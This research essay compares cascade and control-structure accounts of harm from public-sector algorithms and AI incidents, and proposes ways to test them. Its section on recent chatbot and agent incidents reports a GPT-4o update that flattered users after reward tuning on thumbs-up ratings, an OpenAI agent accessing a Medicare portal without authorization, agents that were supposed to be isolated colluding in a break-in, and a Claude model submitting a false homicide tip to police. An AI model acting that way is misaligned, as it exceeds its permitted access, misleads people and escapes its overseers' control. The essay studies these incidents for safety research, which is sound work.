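Researchers have explained the case in quite different ways. Renaud (2021), in *PRECEPT-4-Justice*, looked for the chain of events and its root causes, while Thimbleby (2024), in *Seeing beyond the Post Office Horizon*, treats Horizon as a symptom of deep cultural problems with IT. Both explanations include the bugs, so choosing between them depends on whether better programming alone would have been enough. A bug-free Horizon would have spared the subpostmasters, but the same managers and the same presumption would have remained for the next faulty system.

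### What Dutch researchers added to the safety analysis

Robodebt and Horizon both involved conflicts over what the system was for, which a standard safety analysis may not capture. Engineers and pilots agree that planes should not crash, but ministers, benefits staff and claimants may disagree about whether stopping fraud is worth some wrongful investigations. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) addresses this by doing an actor analysis before STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance. It applies this combination to two agencies that pay Dutch social security benefits, using documents and expert interviews.

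The actor analysis maps who is involved, who has formal power over whom, and what each party wants and can do. Segeren found that the agencies faced conflicting demands. They had to be careful with individuals but also efficient, help citizens while policing them, and control the same algorithms they needed for their work. A new national algorithm supervisor was keen to reduce the risks but had no formal powers at the time. Segeren did the research as an intern with the authority that houses this supervisor and later joined its staff, so the finding comes from someone close to one of the parties.

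STPA then identified six losses, such as unjust investigations and citizens missing out on benefits they are entitled to. Some unsafe control actions occurred where staff used an algorithm, others elsewhere in the agency, for instance in maintenance or monitoring, and the rest outside the agency, in lawmaking and in automatic data transfers between public bodies. In one scenario, two organizations define a term differently, and a change in one database automatically affects decisions elsewhere. This could happen even if each database were correct by its own definition and no caseworker made a mistake.

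Combining the methods also helps to judge whether a remedy is realistic. For the invented agency that suspends 50 claims a week, an analyst using STPA would recommend sending appeal results to the investigators. An actor analysis would then help to judge whether the ministry that set the savings target would accept fewer suspensions as a result. The ministry's position seems to matter, because in Robodebt better information did not change the minds of people who wanted the savings.

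The study is a limited test of the control account. Two of its three hazards, flawed logic and flawed information in algorithms, are component faults, which Leveson and Thomas advise leaving out when identifying hazards. Flawed logic then reappears as the first scenario, so the analysis partly explains a hazard by repeating it. Segeren and colleagues also did not write specific safety constraints, partly because the system was so broad. They were looking for future risks, so their results contain no sequence of events to code.

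They do discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used algorithms and harmed large numbers of families. They say political pressure for efficiency and against fraud in the early 2010s was instrumental in starting it. This is only weak evidence against an origin in the software, because political pressure is not itself a failure. *AI Debris* (2026) reports that families fell into debt and bankruptcy, and that youth protection services removed children from their homes in more than 1,600 instances. With these removals, a failure in the benefits system had reached another institution.

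*AI Debris* also argues that harm can outlast the system that caused it, because old outputs stay in official records and staff keep using its categories. This complicates the proposal to test dependence by fixing a model and watching whether harm returns. If wrongful investigations continued for six months after an upgrade, the cause might be weak control or fraud labels the old model left in the files. Researchers would need to correct the records too, or compare old claimants with new ones.

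| Case | Origin in the software | Fixed order of levels | Transmission | Dependence on a software flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Contradicts: officials chose an unlawful method | Contradicts: a department and Cabinet failed first | Supports: the government took money from 88% of those wrongly charged | Mixed: automation explains the scale, but fixing bugs would not have helped |
| Horizon | Supports, unless an earlier organizational failure counts | Mixed: many subpostmasters were not misled | Supports, but the rate is unknown | Supports, though convictions also needed the Post Office and the courts |
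| Dutch childcare benefits | Contradicts weakly: political pressure came earlier | Unknown | Supports: harm reached youth protection | Unknown |

### What scandals can and cannot tell us

A supporter of the cascade could object that these cases became famous because institutions failed. When a tribunal or manager catches a software error early, no government orders an inquiry. Studying only scandals would then make institutional causes look more common than they are.

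This effect could be large. In a hypothetical set of 200 failing public systems, 180 fail because of a software fault and 20 because of a bad policy. Managers fix 95% of the software faults before they do serious harm, but only half of the bad policies, because fixing those means contradicting a minister. That leaves 9 scandals that began in software and 10 that began in policy. Inquiries would find a top-down origin in 53% of the scandals, although only 10% of the original failures had one.

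The questions investigators must answer also bias what they find. The government directed the Royal Commission to find out who set up the scheme, how and why, and how officials handled concerns about it. An inquiry with that task will inevitably learn a lot about decisions. Only two of the Commission's 57 recommendations directly concern automated decision-making, while many deal with legal advice, Cabinet submissions and oversight. The High Court's *Horizon Issues* judgment (2019) came from a trial about whether the software was reliable, so part of the contrast between the two cases may come from the questions each set out to answer.

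How much the objection matters depends on the claim. Like other collections of incidents, scandals can't show how often software errors spread. They are more useful for studying how institutions come to be damaged, because that requires cases of serious damage, even if the less publicized ones are missing. Selection also can't change the order of events within a case, such as government lawyers questioning averaging in 2014, before Robodebt became famous.

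The older Australian process also offers a comparison, without the need to find another scandal. The same department had used the same kind of tax data for years, with the same gap, but staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a debt. If that process produced far fewer false debts per file, the difference would point to the missing checks and the new rule about proof, because the data had not changed. A researcher would have to account for staff having chosen the files with the largest discrepancies, and would need a random sample of old and new cases with payslips to establish what each person owed.

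## Examine chatbot and agent incidents from 2025 and 2026

Among recent chatbot and agent incidents, invented legal citations are the best candidate for a cascade that starts in the model. A chatbot makes up a court case, a lawyer copies it into a filing, a judge relies on the filing, and other lawyers cite the judge's ruling in good faith.

### Invented citations and the theory that they spread

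Haber argues in *The Invisible Ripple Effect* that AI errors already spread like this through law, medicine and other professions. On this theory, an error gains authority each time somebody reuses it, until nobody can tell it from real knowledge. Haber thinks human errors spread less because they are scattered, as when one lawyer misquotes a case and another misreads a statute. But a chatbot can give the same invented precedent to lawyers at several firms, whose agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

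Haber reports that a search of US federal court opinions from 1980 to 2022 found no lawyer punished under Rule 11, which covers baseless filings, for citing non-existent cases. Haber counts more than 75 federal cases since 2023. The increase is too large to dismiss, but the earlier count may be too low because the search required the word "nonexistent" and would have missed opinions that used "fictitious" or "fabricated" instead. The later cases come from a database whose creator looks specifically for them.

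There is much less evidence that the errors spread after someone files them. Haber counts an error as a ripple effect only if it persists and other people take it up. An invented case that a judge catches is therefore an ordinary error, as in the 979 court cases the article counts up to March 2026. Haber concedes that detection makes the effect hard to prove, and proposes no formal method for finding it.

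### How far the known citations got

The 979 cases come from a public list maintained by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. The list had grown to 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About two-thirds are American (1,492 of 2,184 in October, according to Vaquill AI), partly because US court records are easier to search. A British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by then (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

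Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. A researcher who used the list to test where incidents begin would therefore trace nearly every one to the model, regardless of where incidents in courts usually begin. The rule also means that someone noticed the problem in nearly every listed case.

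The list has columns for who used the AI, which tool they used, what it made up and what penalty followed, but none for who spotted the fabrication or how far it had got by then. No published study appears to have counted cases by the stage the fabrication reached.

| Where the invented citation stopped | Known cases |
|---|---|
| The user checked it and left it out | Nobody counts these |
| A colleague caught it before filing | Nobody counts these |
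| The court or the other side caught it after filing | Nearly all of the 2,334 |
| It appeared in a judge's decision, which the judge then withdrew | At least two in the United States |
| Later courts followed it | Haber identifies none |

Many rows could be missing. If courts and opponents catch a share *d* of the filings that contain invented citations, the number missed is the number caught × (1 − *d*) / *d*. With 2,334 caught, they missed about 260 if they catch 90%, but more than 9,300 if they catch only 20%.

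Researchers could estimate *d* by taking a random sample of filings, checking whether every cited case exists, and reading the rulings that followed. If 100 of the filings cited invented cases and judges cited those cases in two rulings, the transmission rate from filing to court would be 2%. Filings from before 2022 would provide a baseline for human error. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the Free Law Project's free tools for this kind of checking.

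Most of the known cases don't follow the full sequence of levels. Hicks notes that the majority involve people representing themselves, so the error passes from the chatbot to one person and then straight to a court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a law firm stood between the chatbot and the court but failed to catch the error. When the judge and opposing counsel questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The $5,000 fine was for this refusal to correct the record as well as the original mistake.

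The number of new cases has started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks invented citations are not a major problem. Based on a May 2025 news report, Haber expected better models to produce more errors, and more convincing ones.

If Charlotin is right about the cause, the decline is good evidence for the dependence part of the cascade claim, because it would mean that improving the model reduced the harm further along. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully after three years of fines, and judges may have stopped writing about fabrications that no longer surprise them. The counts for the latest quarters will probably rise as more decisions come to light. The list also depends on the work of one man, who told Bloomberg Government's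 *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that it was "starting to feel a bit too much" when he was adding five or six cases a day. A researcher could separate these explanations by asking each new model the same legal questions and comparing how often it fabricates material with the number of court cases.

### A court order with invented plaintiffs

The clearest example of AI errors reaching a ruling is an order that the federal judge Henry Wingate issued in Mississippi on 20 July 2025. It temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. An appeals court later found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited statements from four people who may not exist (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI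 case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*).

In a letter to the courts' administrators, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but this one went onto the public record without that review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". According to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, another US judge withdrew a decision after an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and that decision had also skipped the usual review.

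Of the cases so far, Wingate's comes closest to the full cascade: a tool produced errors, a clerk accepted them, and the judge's chambers issued a court order based partly on fabricated material. This damaged the institution because the court did its own work worse. The missed review also counts as a failure under the coding rules because it broke the chambers' own standard, but it happened after the errors had entered the draft.

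The first link is an inference. Wingate doesn't say in the letter that Perplexity invented the plaintiffs, and a coder would need the clerk's prompts and the tool's answers to be sure. His root cause also depends on where he chose to stop tracing causes. Someone else could have gone one step further back and blamed the tool.

The later events are harder to attribute to AI. The state pointed out the errors within two days, and the court replaced the order, but the corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. Wingate also issued a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that during the appeal, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision, but the order alone is not enough to answer that.

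On 22 October 2026, the appeals court cancelled the injunction and ordered a new judge for the case, without deciding whether the law is constitutional. According to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026), Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime. The teachers, students and others who had sued lost their protection, although the fabrications were not theirs. But the court also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so they might have lost that protection anyway.

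### GPT-4o and the decision to release it

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update that flattered users, tested it and chose to release it, so the order of events can be studied within a single company. The only account of those decisions is OpenAI's own.

During this stage of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The update also included changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

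Before release, the update generally did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. No test required for release measured this kind of flattery, usually called sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

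OpenAI admits that its user trial did not have the right signals to detect the problem. The trial's measures also included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If those ratings rewarded flattery during training, they probably rewarded it in the trial too.

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday night, it had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

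Several events could count as the first failure. In the table, a decision or omission counts only if it broke a standard in force at the time. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

| Possible first failure | When | Did it break a known standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Having no release test for sycophancy | Before the update | No, as far as OpenAI's account shows |
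| Rewarding thumbs-up ratings | During training | No |
| The model's flattery | By the end of training | Yes, the Model Spec discourages it |
| Launching despite the testers' doubts | After testing | No, concerns about personality did not formally block a launch |

By this rule, the model failed first, which supports the claim about origin. A supporter of the control account could fairly object that OpenAI avoids blame under the rule because its standards were too weak. The company seems to agree that they were, since it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch. If an internal document from before April had already required a sycophancy test, the organization would have failed first.

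The choice of source can also change how an incident is coded. A shorter explanation that OpenAI published earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts or the missing test. A coder who read only this explanation would record a training problem and miss the decision to launch.

Even with its origin in the model, the flaw reached the organization before individual users, which is not the cascade's order. OpenAI gave the testers' warning too little weight, but this was not a case of missing feedback, because the warning reached the people who could stop the release.

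Nobody knows how much harm the update did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI says the model could validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions, but neither post-mortem identifies anyone who was harmed. The rollback offers an unusually good test of dependence, because the model changed twice within a week while its users stayed much the same. OpenAI could compare how often people told ChatGPT about a rash decision before, during and after those days.

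### Two agents on government websites

A chatbot's error usually affects a public institution only if a person acts on it, but an agent can get into an institution's systems without misleading anyone. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorization. The government disclosed that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The agent reached four government systems in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's statement.

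OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity. It had started that review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluator METR found that many supposedly isolated agents had communicated and acted together in that attack. A form with a single row for "the model" would not capture that interaction.

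The second case took place on 18 July. Anthropic had assigned its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness.

Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the company acknowledged in a report that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The Philadelphia police said their system had flagged the false homicide tip as spam and that nobody had passed it on for investigation.

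Both companies were slow to notice what their agents had done.

| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 June | 18 July |
| The company found out | Mid-August, about 58 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| The company disclosed it | 10 September, by email to the agency | 9 October, in a public report |
| Time from discovery to that disclosure | About 26 days | 11 days |

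The date of Anthropic's discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local television station.

Public criticism focused on the delay. Australia's prime minister said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the Philadelphia police called the delay in their case "unacceptable". OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

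But most of the delay came before either company knew anything had happened. If OpenAI had told Australia on the day it found the breach, Australia would have waited about 58 days instead of 84. A legal deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident cannot shorten the time before discovery. Shortening that time would take monitoring that detects unauthorized actions within hours, which both companies seem to have lacked. OpenAI found the breach only because another incident had prompted it to look. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches unauthorized actions.

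The Australian government was also slow to respond. OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, but the agency did not inform the Australian Signals Directorate, a national security agency, until 15 September, or ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to document further delays in Canberra. These delays belong on the separate list of responses, unless they made the damage worse, for example by leaving the portal open to someone else.

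Coding where each incident began depends on what the agent was allowed to do. A false witness statement about a murder could well count as "destructive", in which case the model disobeyed its instructions and failed first. Another coder could say the model did what Anthropic asked by making up a task and carrying it out. The harm would then come from an instruction that didn't mention forms and a decision to let a model practise on real websites. In the Medicare case, a coder would need the agent's instructions and access rights from June. The portal also had a weakness that existed before the agent found it, so the government agency may have failed first if that weakness broke its own security standards.

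Both incidents spread directly from the model to an institution, but the harm seems to have been limited. The false tip entered police records and went no further. We can't tell whether the spam filter was a reliable safeguard or the police were lucky, since the filter might also have caught a genuine tip. In Australia, the prime minister called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

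The table codes each case on the four parts of the claim. "Documented" means a record or a named party describes the link, "inferred" means the link is the most likely explanation, and "unknown" means the evidence does not settle whether the link exists.

| Case | Origin in the model | Fixed order of levels | Transmission | Dependence on the model flaw | Who supplied the key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
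| Invented citations | Supports, but the list admits few other cases (documented) | Contradicts for most: no organization in between (documented) | Supports as far as filings (documented); rate of reaching rulings unknown | Supports (inferred from how rare such cases were before 2023) | Courts |
| Mississippi order | Supports (inferred) | Supports (documented from the draft onwards) | Supports as far as the first order (documented); effect on the injunction unknown | Supports for the first order (inferred); unknown for the injunction | The judge on the cause, the appeals court on the errors |
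| GPT-4o update | Supports, unless the missing test counts as a failure (documented) | Contradicts: the organization came before the users (documented) | Flattery reached users (documented); harm unknown | Unknown until someone measures harm before and after the rollback | OpenAI alone |
| Medicare portal | Unknown | Contradicts: no misled individual (inferred) | Supports: the agent reached government systems (documented) | Unknown: the portal's weakness was also necessary | OpenAI on the discovery, the government on the access and its own response |
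| Police tip | Unknown: depends on how coders read the instructions | Contradicts: no misled individual (documented) | Stopped before any investigation (documented) | Supports, if the false statement counts as a flaw (inferred) | Anthropic on the instructions, the police on what happened to the tip |

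## Judge which model explains the incidents better

Incidents such as Horizon and the Mississippi court order fit the cascade fairly well, but others, such as Robodebt, contradict it. Supporters of either account can therefore cite cases in its favor. To choose between the accounts, researchers have to agree on what makes one explanation better than another and how much weight to give each finding.

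### What a better explanation would do

Five criteria seem reasonable: how many incidents an account covers, whether it predicts facts nobody used to build it, whether independent analysts agree when they apply it, how much work it takes to apply, and whether fixes based on it stop the harm from recurring.

The control account covers the most incidents because it is broad enough to fit almost any incident. An account should therefore get credit for covering an incident only if a different course of events would have counted against it. By that standard, the cascade account's poor fit with Robodebt counts partly in its favor, because it shows that the account is specific enough for evidence to contradict it.

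Prediction is a stricter test than explanation, because anyone who has read a court's ruling can explain why an agency went wrong. It is much harder to use only documents from before the harm to predict, say, whether complaints reached a manager.

Agreement between analysts can't show that an account is true, but if they reach different results from the same documents, the results depend on who did the analysis, and researchers can't learn much from them. The time a method takes matters when choosing which method to use, but it isn't evidence about which account is true. If a control analysis takes twice as long, a team with a fixed budget can study 50 incidents instead of 100.

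Recurrence matters most in practice, because people investigate incidents mainly to prevent the next one. It is also the criterion with the least evidence.

### Why a longer list of causes proves little

Researchers often compare methods by counting the causes or hazards that analysts find with each. This measure strongly favors the control account. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that many people consider the causes that STPA covers to be a superset of those that older methods cover. If a chain analysis of the benefits case lists four causes, a control analysis can list the same four and add the missing test, the quota of forty files and the lack of a route for complaints. The control analysis would then have the higher count, seven to four, even if the three additions made no difference.

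The best-known experiment on STPA, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), has this problem. It compared STPA with two methods based on chains of events. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backward through the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and asks how it might fail and what would follow. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. They wrote safety requirements for each system's software.

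| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

The figures in the first column add up to 100%, so each method's score is its share of everything the groups wrote down. A longer list therefore scores higher, even if the extra items are trivial. The types of requirement came partly from a classification in Leveson's own book, which probably helped STPA in the second column. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the results come from three lists per method rather than from 21 separate students.

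In the experiment, beginners produced more requirements with STPA and took longer, but this does not show that the additional requirements would prevent accidents. A fairer count would include only causes that are more common in harmful deployments than in similar harmless ones.

### How much a finding is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one account over another:

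likelihood ratio = P(finding | account A) / P(finding | account B)

If a finding has a probability of 0.8 under one account and 0.3 under the other, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first. Someone who thought the two accounts equally likely should now give the first a probability of about 73%. If the finding is equally probable under both accounts, the ratio is 1 and even a dramatic finding should not change how likely each account seems.

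Not finding something is also evidence. In this example, the finding is absent with probability 0.2 under the first account and 0.7 under the second, so its absence favours the second by 3.5 to 1. Small changes in the count can therefore change the result a lot. If the finding turns up in eight of ten independent incidents, the combined ratio is about 209 to 1 for the first account. Six in ten gives only 2.4 to 1, and five in ten gives nearly 4 to 1 for the second account. A researcher who reports only the incidents that contain the finding will badly overstate the case for the first account.

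The table applies this to three findings that often come up in disputes about AI incidents. The probabilities are invented, and supporters of each account would have to agree on real ones before looking at the cases.

| Finding | Probability if the control account is right | Probability if the cascade is right | If present, favours | If absent, favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody documented a warning and nobody acted on it | 0.8 | 0.6 | Control, 1.3 to 1 | Cascade, 2 to 1 |
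| The harm occurred with no malfunction | 0.4 | 0.1 | Control, 4 to 1 | Cascade, 1.5 to 1 |
| The harm returned after a model fix | 0.6 | 0.1 | Control, 6 to 1 | Cascade, 2.25 to 1 |

An ignored warning is only weak evidence for the control account. Kroll and colleagues write that people knew about the hazards behind many famous disasters and did not act on them. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. But people in large organizations give warnings all the time, and a flawed model gives its testers plenty to warn about, so the cascade also predicts many ignored warnings. The subject of the warning matters more. Both accounts can explain a caseworker's complaint that the chatbot gave wrong answers. The control account is the better explanation if she complained that nobody had time to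 read the files and her message never reached anyone who could change the quota. Such a specific finding might have a probability of only 0.4 under the control account and 0.1 under the cascade, but its ratio of 4 to 1 makes it three times as strong as an ignored warning in general.

Harm without a malfunction is better evidence, provided that coders can recognize it. Suppose they miss one in five real model flaws, perhaps because the developer has not published a specification. They will record "no malfunction" in 52% of incidents if the control account is right and in 28% if the cascade is right, so the ratio falls from 4:1 to about 1.9:1. The dispute over whether the health care algorithm had a flaw shows how easily coders could miss one.

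Recurrence after a fix has the highest ratio of the three, but it can take years to test. If the underlying problem causes harm once every two years on average, there is a 78% chance that nothing will happen in the first six months even if the fix was useless. After four years, that chance falls to about 14%. The fix must also have reduced the model's errors, because both accounts predict recurrence if the new model makes as many errors as the old one.

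The three ratios can be multiplied only if the findings are independent under each account. For an incident that has all three findings, the product is 32 to 1. But an organization that ignores warnings is also likely to fix the wrong thing, so the true ratio could be much lower.

### What comparisons on the same accident found

Safety researchers have repeatedly applied several methods to one accident and compared the results. In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012) compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on the Mangatepopo gorge accident, in which six students and their teacher drowned during a guided walk. The results differed significantly, and Salmon and colleagues recommended a version of AcciMap with a fixed list of failure types for each industry. But a separate analyst applied each method, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from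 the methods and how much from the analysts.

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, studied the 2007 train derailment near Grayrigg, England, which killed one passenger. The train ran over a set of points, the movable rails that direct trains from one track to another, after the bars that held these rails at the right distance had failed one after another. Five days earlier, a track manager had forgotten an inspection that should have revealed the damage. Underwood analysed the accident with STAMP and with a model that Australian investigators had based on Reason's Swiss cheese model, and Waterson used AcciMap.

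All three analyses covered the whole system up to the regulator. STAMP described missing feedback most clearly, but it took about twice as long as either of the others, and its results did not fit into one diagram. Underwood and Waterson call the newer methods "an evolution, rather than a revolution". Their study could not measure reliability, because they reviewed each other's work and discussed differences until they agreed. All three analyses also relied on the same official report, which lacked information that AcciMap and STAMP required, such as the government's influence. A better method cannot recover evidence that investigators never collected, and this limitation will be worse for AI incidents known only from the news.

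*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The two that used STAMP shared 65% of their causes, and the two that used AcciMap shared 38%. The overlap between a STAMP analysis and an AcciMap analysis was as low as 8%. These percentages come from very few comparisons, but an 8% overlap is a serious concern for anyone who relies on a single analysis to identify an accident's causes.

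*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test. Thirty safety professionals learned AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet, a newer method that connects failures to the tasks people were doing. They applied all three to the 2018 Uber crash, and again four weeks later. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0.8 is strong and 0 means no relationship. Between different analysts, the typical score was 0.49 for CAST, 0.34 for AcciNet and 0.31 for AcciMap. The analysts' agreement with their own earlier work was also well below 0.8, at 0.47 to 0.49.

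The researchers gave participants the causes and the control structure, and these scores would probably have been worse if participants had needed to work them out themselves. But most participants had little experience with the methods, and specialists might do better.

The most important result for the cascade is about links between causes, which participants drew only in the AcciMap exercise. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* reports that participants placed causes at the right level fairly consistently. But on average, only 36% of the links a participant drew in the second session had also appeared in the first, and two different analysts typically shared about 27%. Order, transmission and dependence are all claims about links, so a study that asks coders to draw arrows from memory and judgment would mostly measure noise. CAST's better score doesn't solve this, because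 its users only sorted causes into types of control and feedback failure.

Agreement with experts was no better. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared trained participants' results with an expert analysis and found that all three methods did moderately well, but none was satisfactory. The expert analysis could itself be wrong, so even a perfect match would have shown only that people can learn to think like experts.

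Evidence on prediction is encouraging but limited. *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) describes a blind test on the controls of a turbine that drives an emergency cooling pump in a nuclear power plant. The turbine had reached an unsafe speed in real operation without any component failing. Analysts using STPA identified the problem, a command to open the steam valve further when the turbine was already too fast. One of their possible explanations was that the signal enabling the controller arrived too late. Predictions of this kind would support the control account, but this is a single success, reported by a leading advocate of the method, and the analysts also listed many other possible causes, including broken sensors and corrupted signals.

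*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) reports on seminars and workshops on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for about 60 staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Participants found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and Thomas concludes that small teams with varied backgrounds can reach consistent results. The staff were more cautious, writing that they did not have a good understanding of what affects the quality of an STPA and that quality depends on the competence of those who do it. Becoming competent takes time. One extensive training class lasts 80 hours, and the report describes work on real projects as the most effective way to produce experts.

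These studies support using structured methods to investigate AI incidents, but they provide little evidence about the cascade. AcciMap, STAMP, HFACS and the Australian model are all designed to find causes at several levels, so comparing them can't show whether a simple chain would have done as well. Only the student experiment included methods based on chains, and it concerned hazards in three machines. None of the comparisons tested whether the recommendations prevented another accident.

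The Grayrigg records contain one small example of recurrence. On 7 January 2007, an inspection found that the fasteners on one of the bars had failed, and workers replaced them. The same joint failed again within about five weeks. The gap between the rails was too wide, so passing wheels kept striking one of them, and nobody had trained the maintenance teams in the correct setting. Replacing the fasteners did not remove the cause of the failure. A defender of the chain model could reply that the workers had repaired the wrong link, and that adjusting the gap would have been enough. Both explanations are plausible, and records of what happened at other sets of points after Network Rail, the track's operator, changed its training or its settings would help show which is right.

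### A cascade as one path through a control structure

A natural compromise is to treat a cascade as one path through a control structure. The structure shows everyone who could have stopped an error, and the cascade shows how this error got past them. At Grayrigg, the bars failed in sequence, which looks like a chain, and the forgotten inspection and lack of training explain why nobody interrupted it. Engineers in the nuclear industry already combine the two approaches by inserting unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees.

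This compromise is a sensible way to organize an investigation, but it can fail to show which account is right. Every incident follows some path, so if analysts draw the path after reading the case, the compromise will fit every incident. It would fit Robodebt, where the path began with officials, as well as it fits Horizon, which means it has dropped the cascade's claim about where harm begins.

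The compromise becomes informative when it makes numerical predictions. Suppose an analyst maps the benefits agency's control structure in advance and finds four ways for an error to reach a claimant: a wrong answer from the chatbot, an outdated memo, a misread rule and a typing mistake. The analyst predicts that 70% of the harm comes through the chatbot, and that 40% of that harm would reach claimants by another route if the chatbot were perfect. Perfecting the chatbot should then remove 42% of all harm (0.7 × 0.6), and a reduction of only 5% would show that the analyst was wrong.

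Stated this way, the compromise lets researchers settle the dispute between the theories by measurement. The cascade account is right about a system to the extent that most of the harm comes through the path from the model and closing that path does not shift the harm to another. The answer may differ between legal citations, where few other routes produce invented cases, and welfare decisions, where many routes produce wrongful debts. If so, researchers could say which account works better for each kind of system, but it would make little sense to choose one for all AI incidents.

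The compromise should also specify which controls would block the path and how effective each would be. Saying that better oversight would have helped is not a useful test, because it is true of nearly any incident. A testable prediction would be that a second caseworker will catch 60% of the chatbot's errors but only 20% of errors from an outdated memo that both caseworkers use.

### A study that could decide

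Researchers should sample deployments rather than incidents. They could use procurement records to list all public agencies in several countries that began using language models for benefits, tax or licensing decisions in a given year. The agencies would have to keep their logs, appeals and internal messages for three years. Each month, researchers would check a random sample of the models' outputs and of the agencies' decisions, including those nobody complained about. At the end, they would select up to 150 deployments that caused serious harm, under a definition fixed at the start, and the same number of similar deployments that did not.

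Two teams would code all 300 deployments without seeing each other's work. Each team would apply both accounts, starting with the cascade form for half of its cases and the control structure for the other half. This avoids the weakness of the Mangatepopo study, where differences between the methods' results could have come from differences between the analysts. Supporters of the two accounts would write the predictions and agree on the probabilities, but would not code any cases.

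The coding would have two stages, because coders can't trace the order of events in an incident without knowing what happened. In the first stage, they would receive only documents from before any harm, with no indication of how the deployment turned out. They would compare the model with its specification, draw the control structure and score its weaknesses. After submitting those scores, they would receive the records of the harmful cases and code the order of events and the links.

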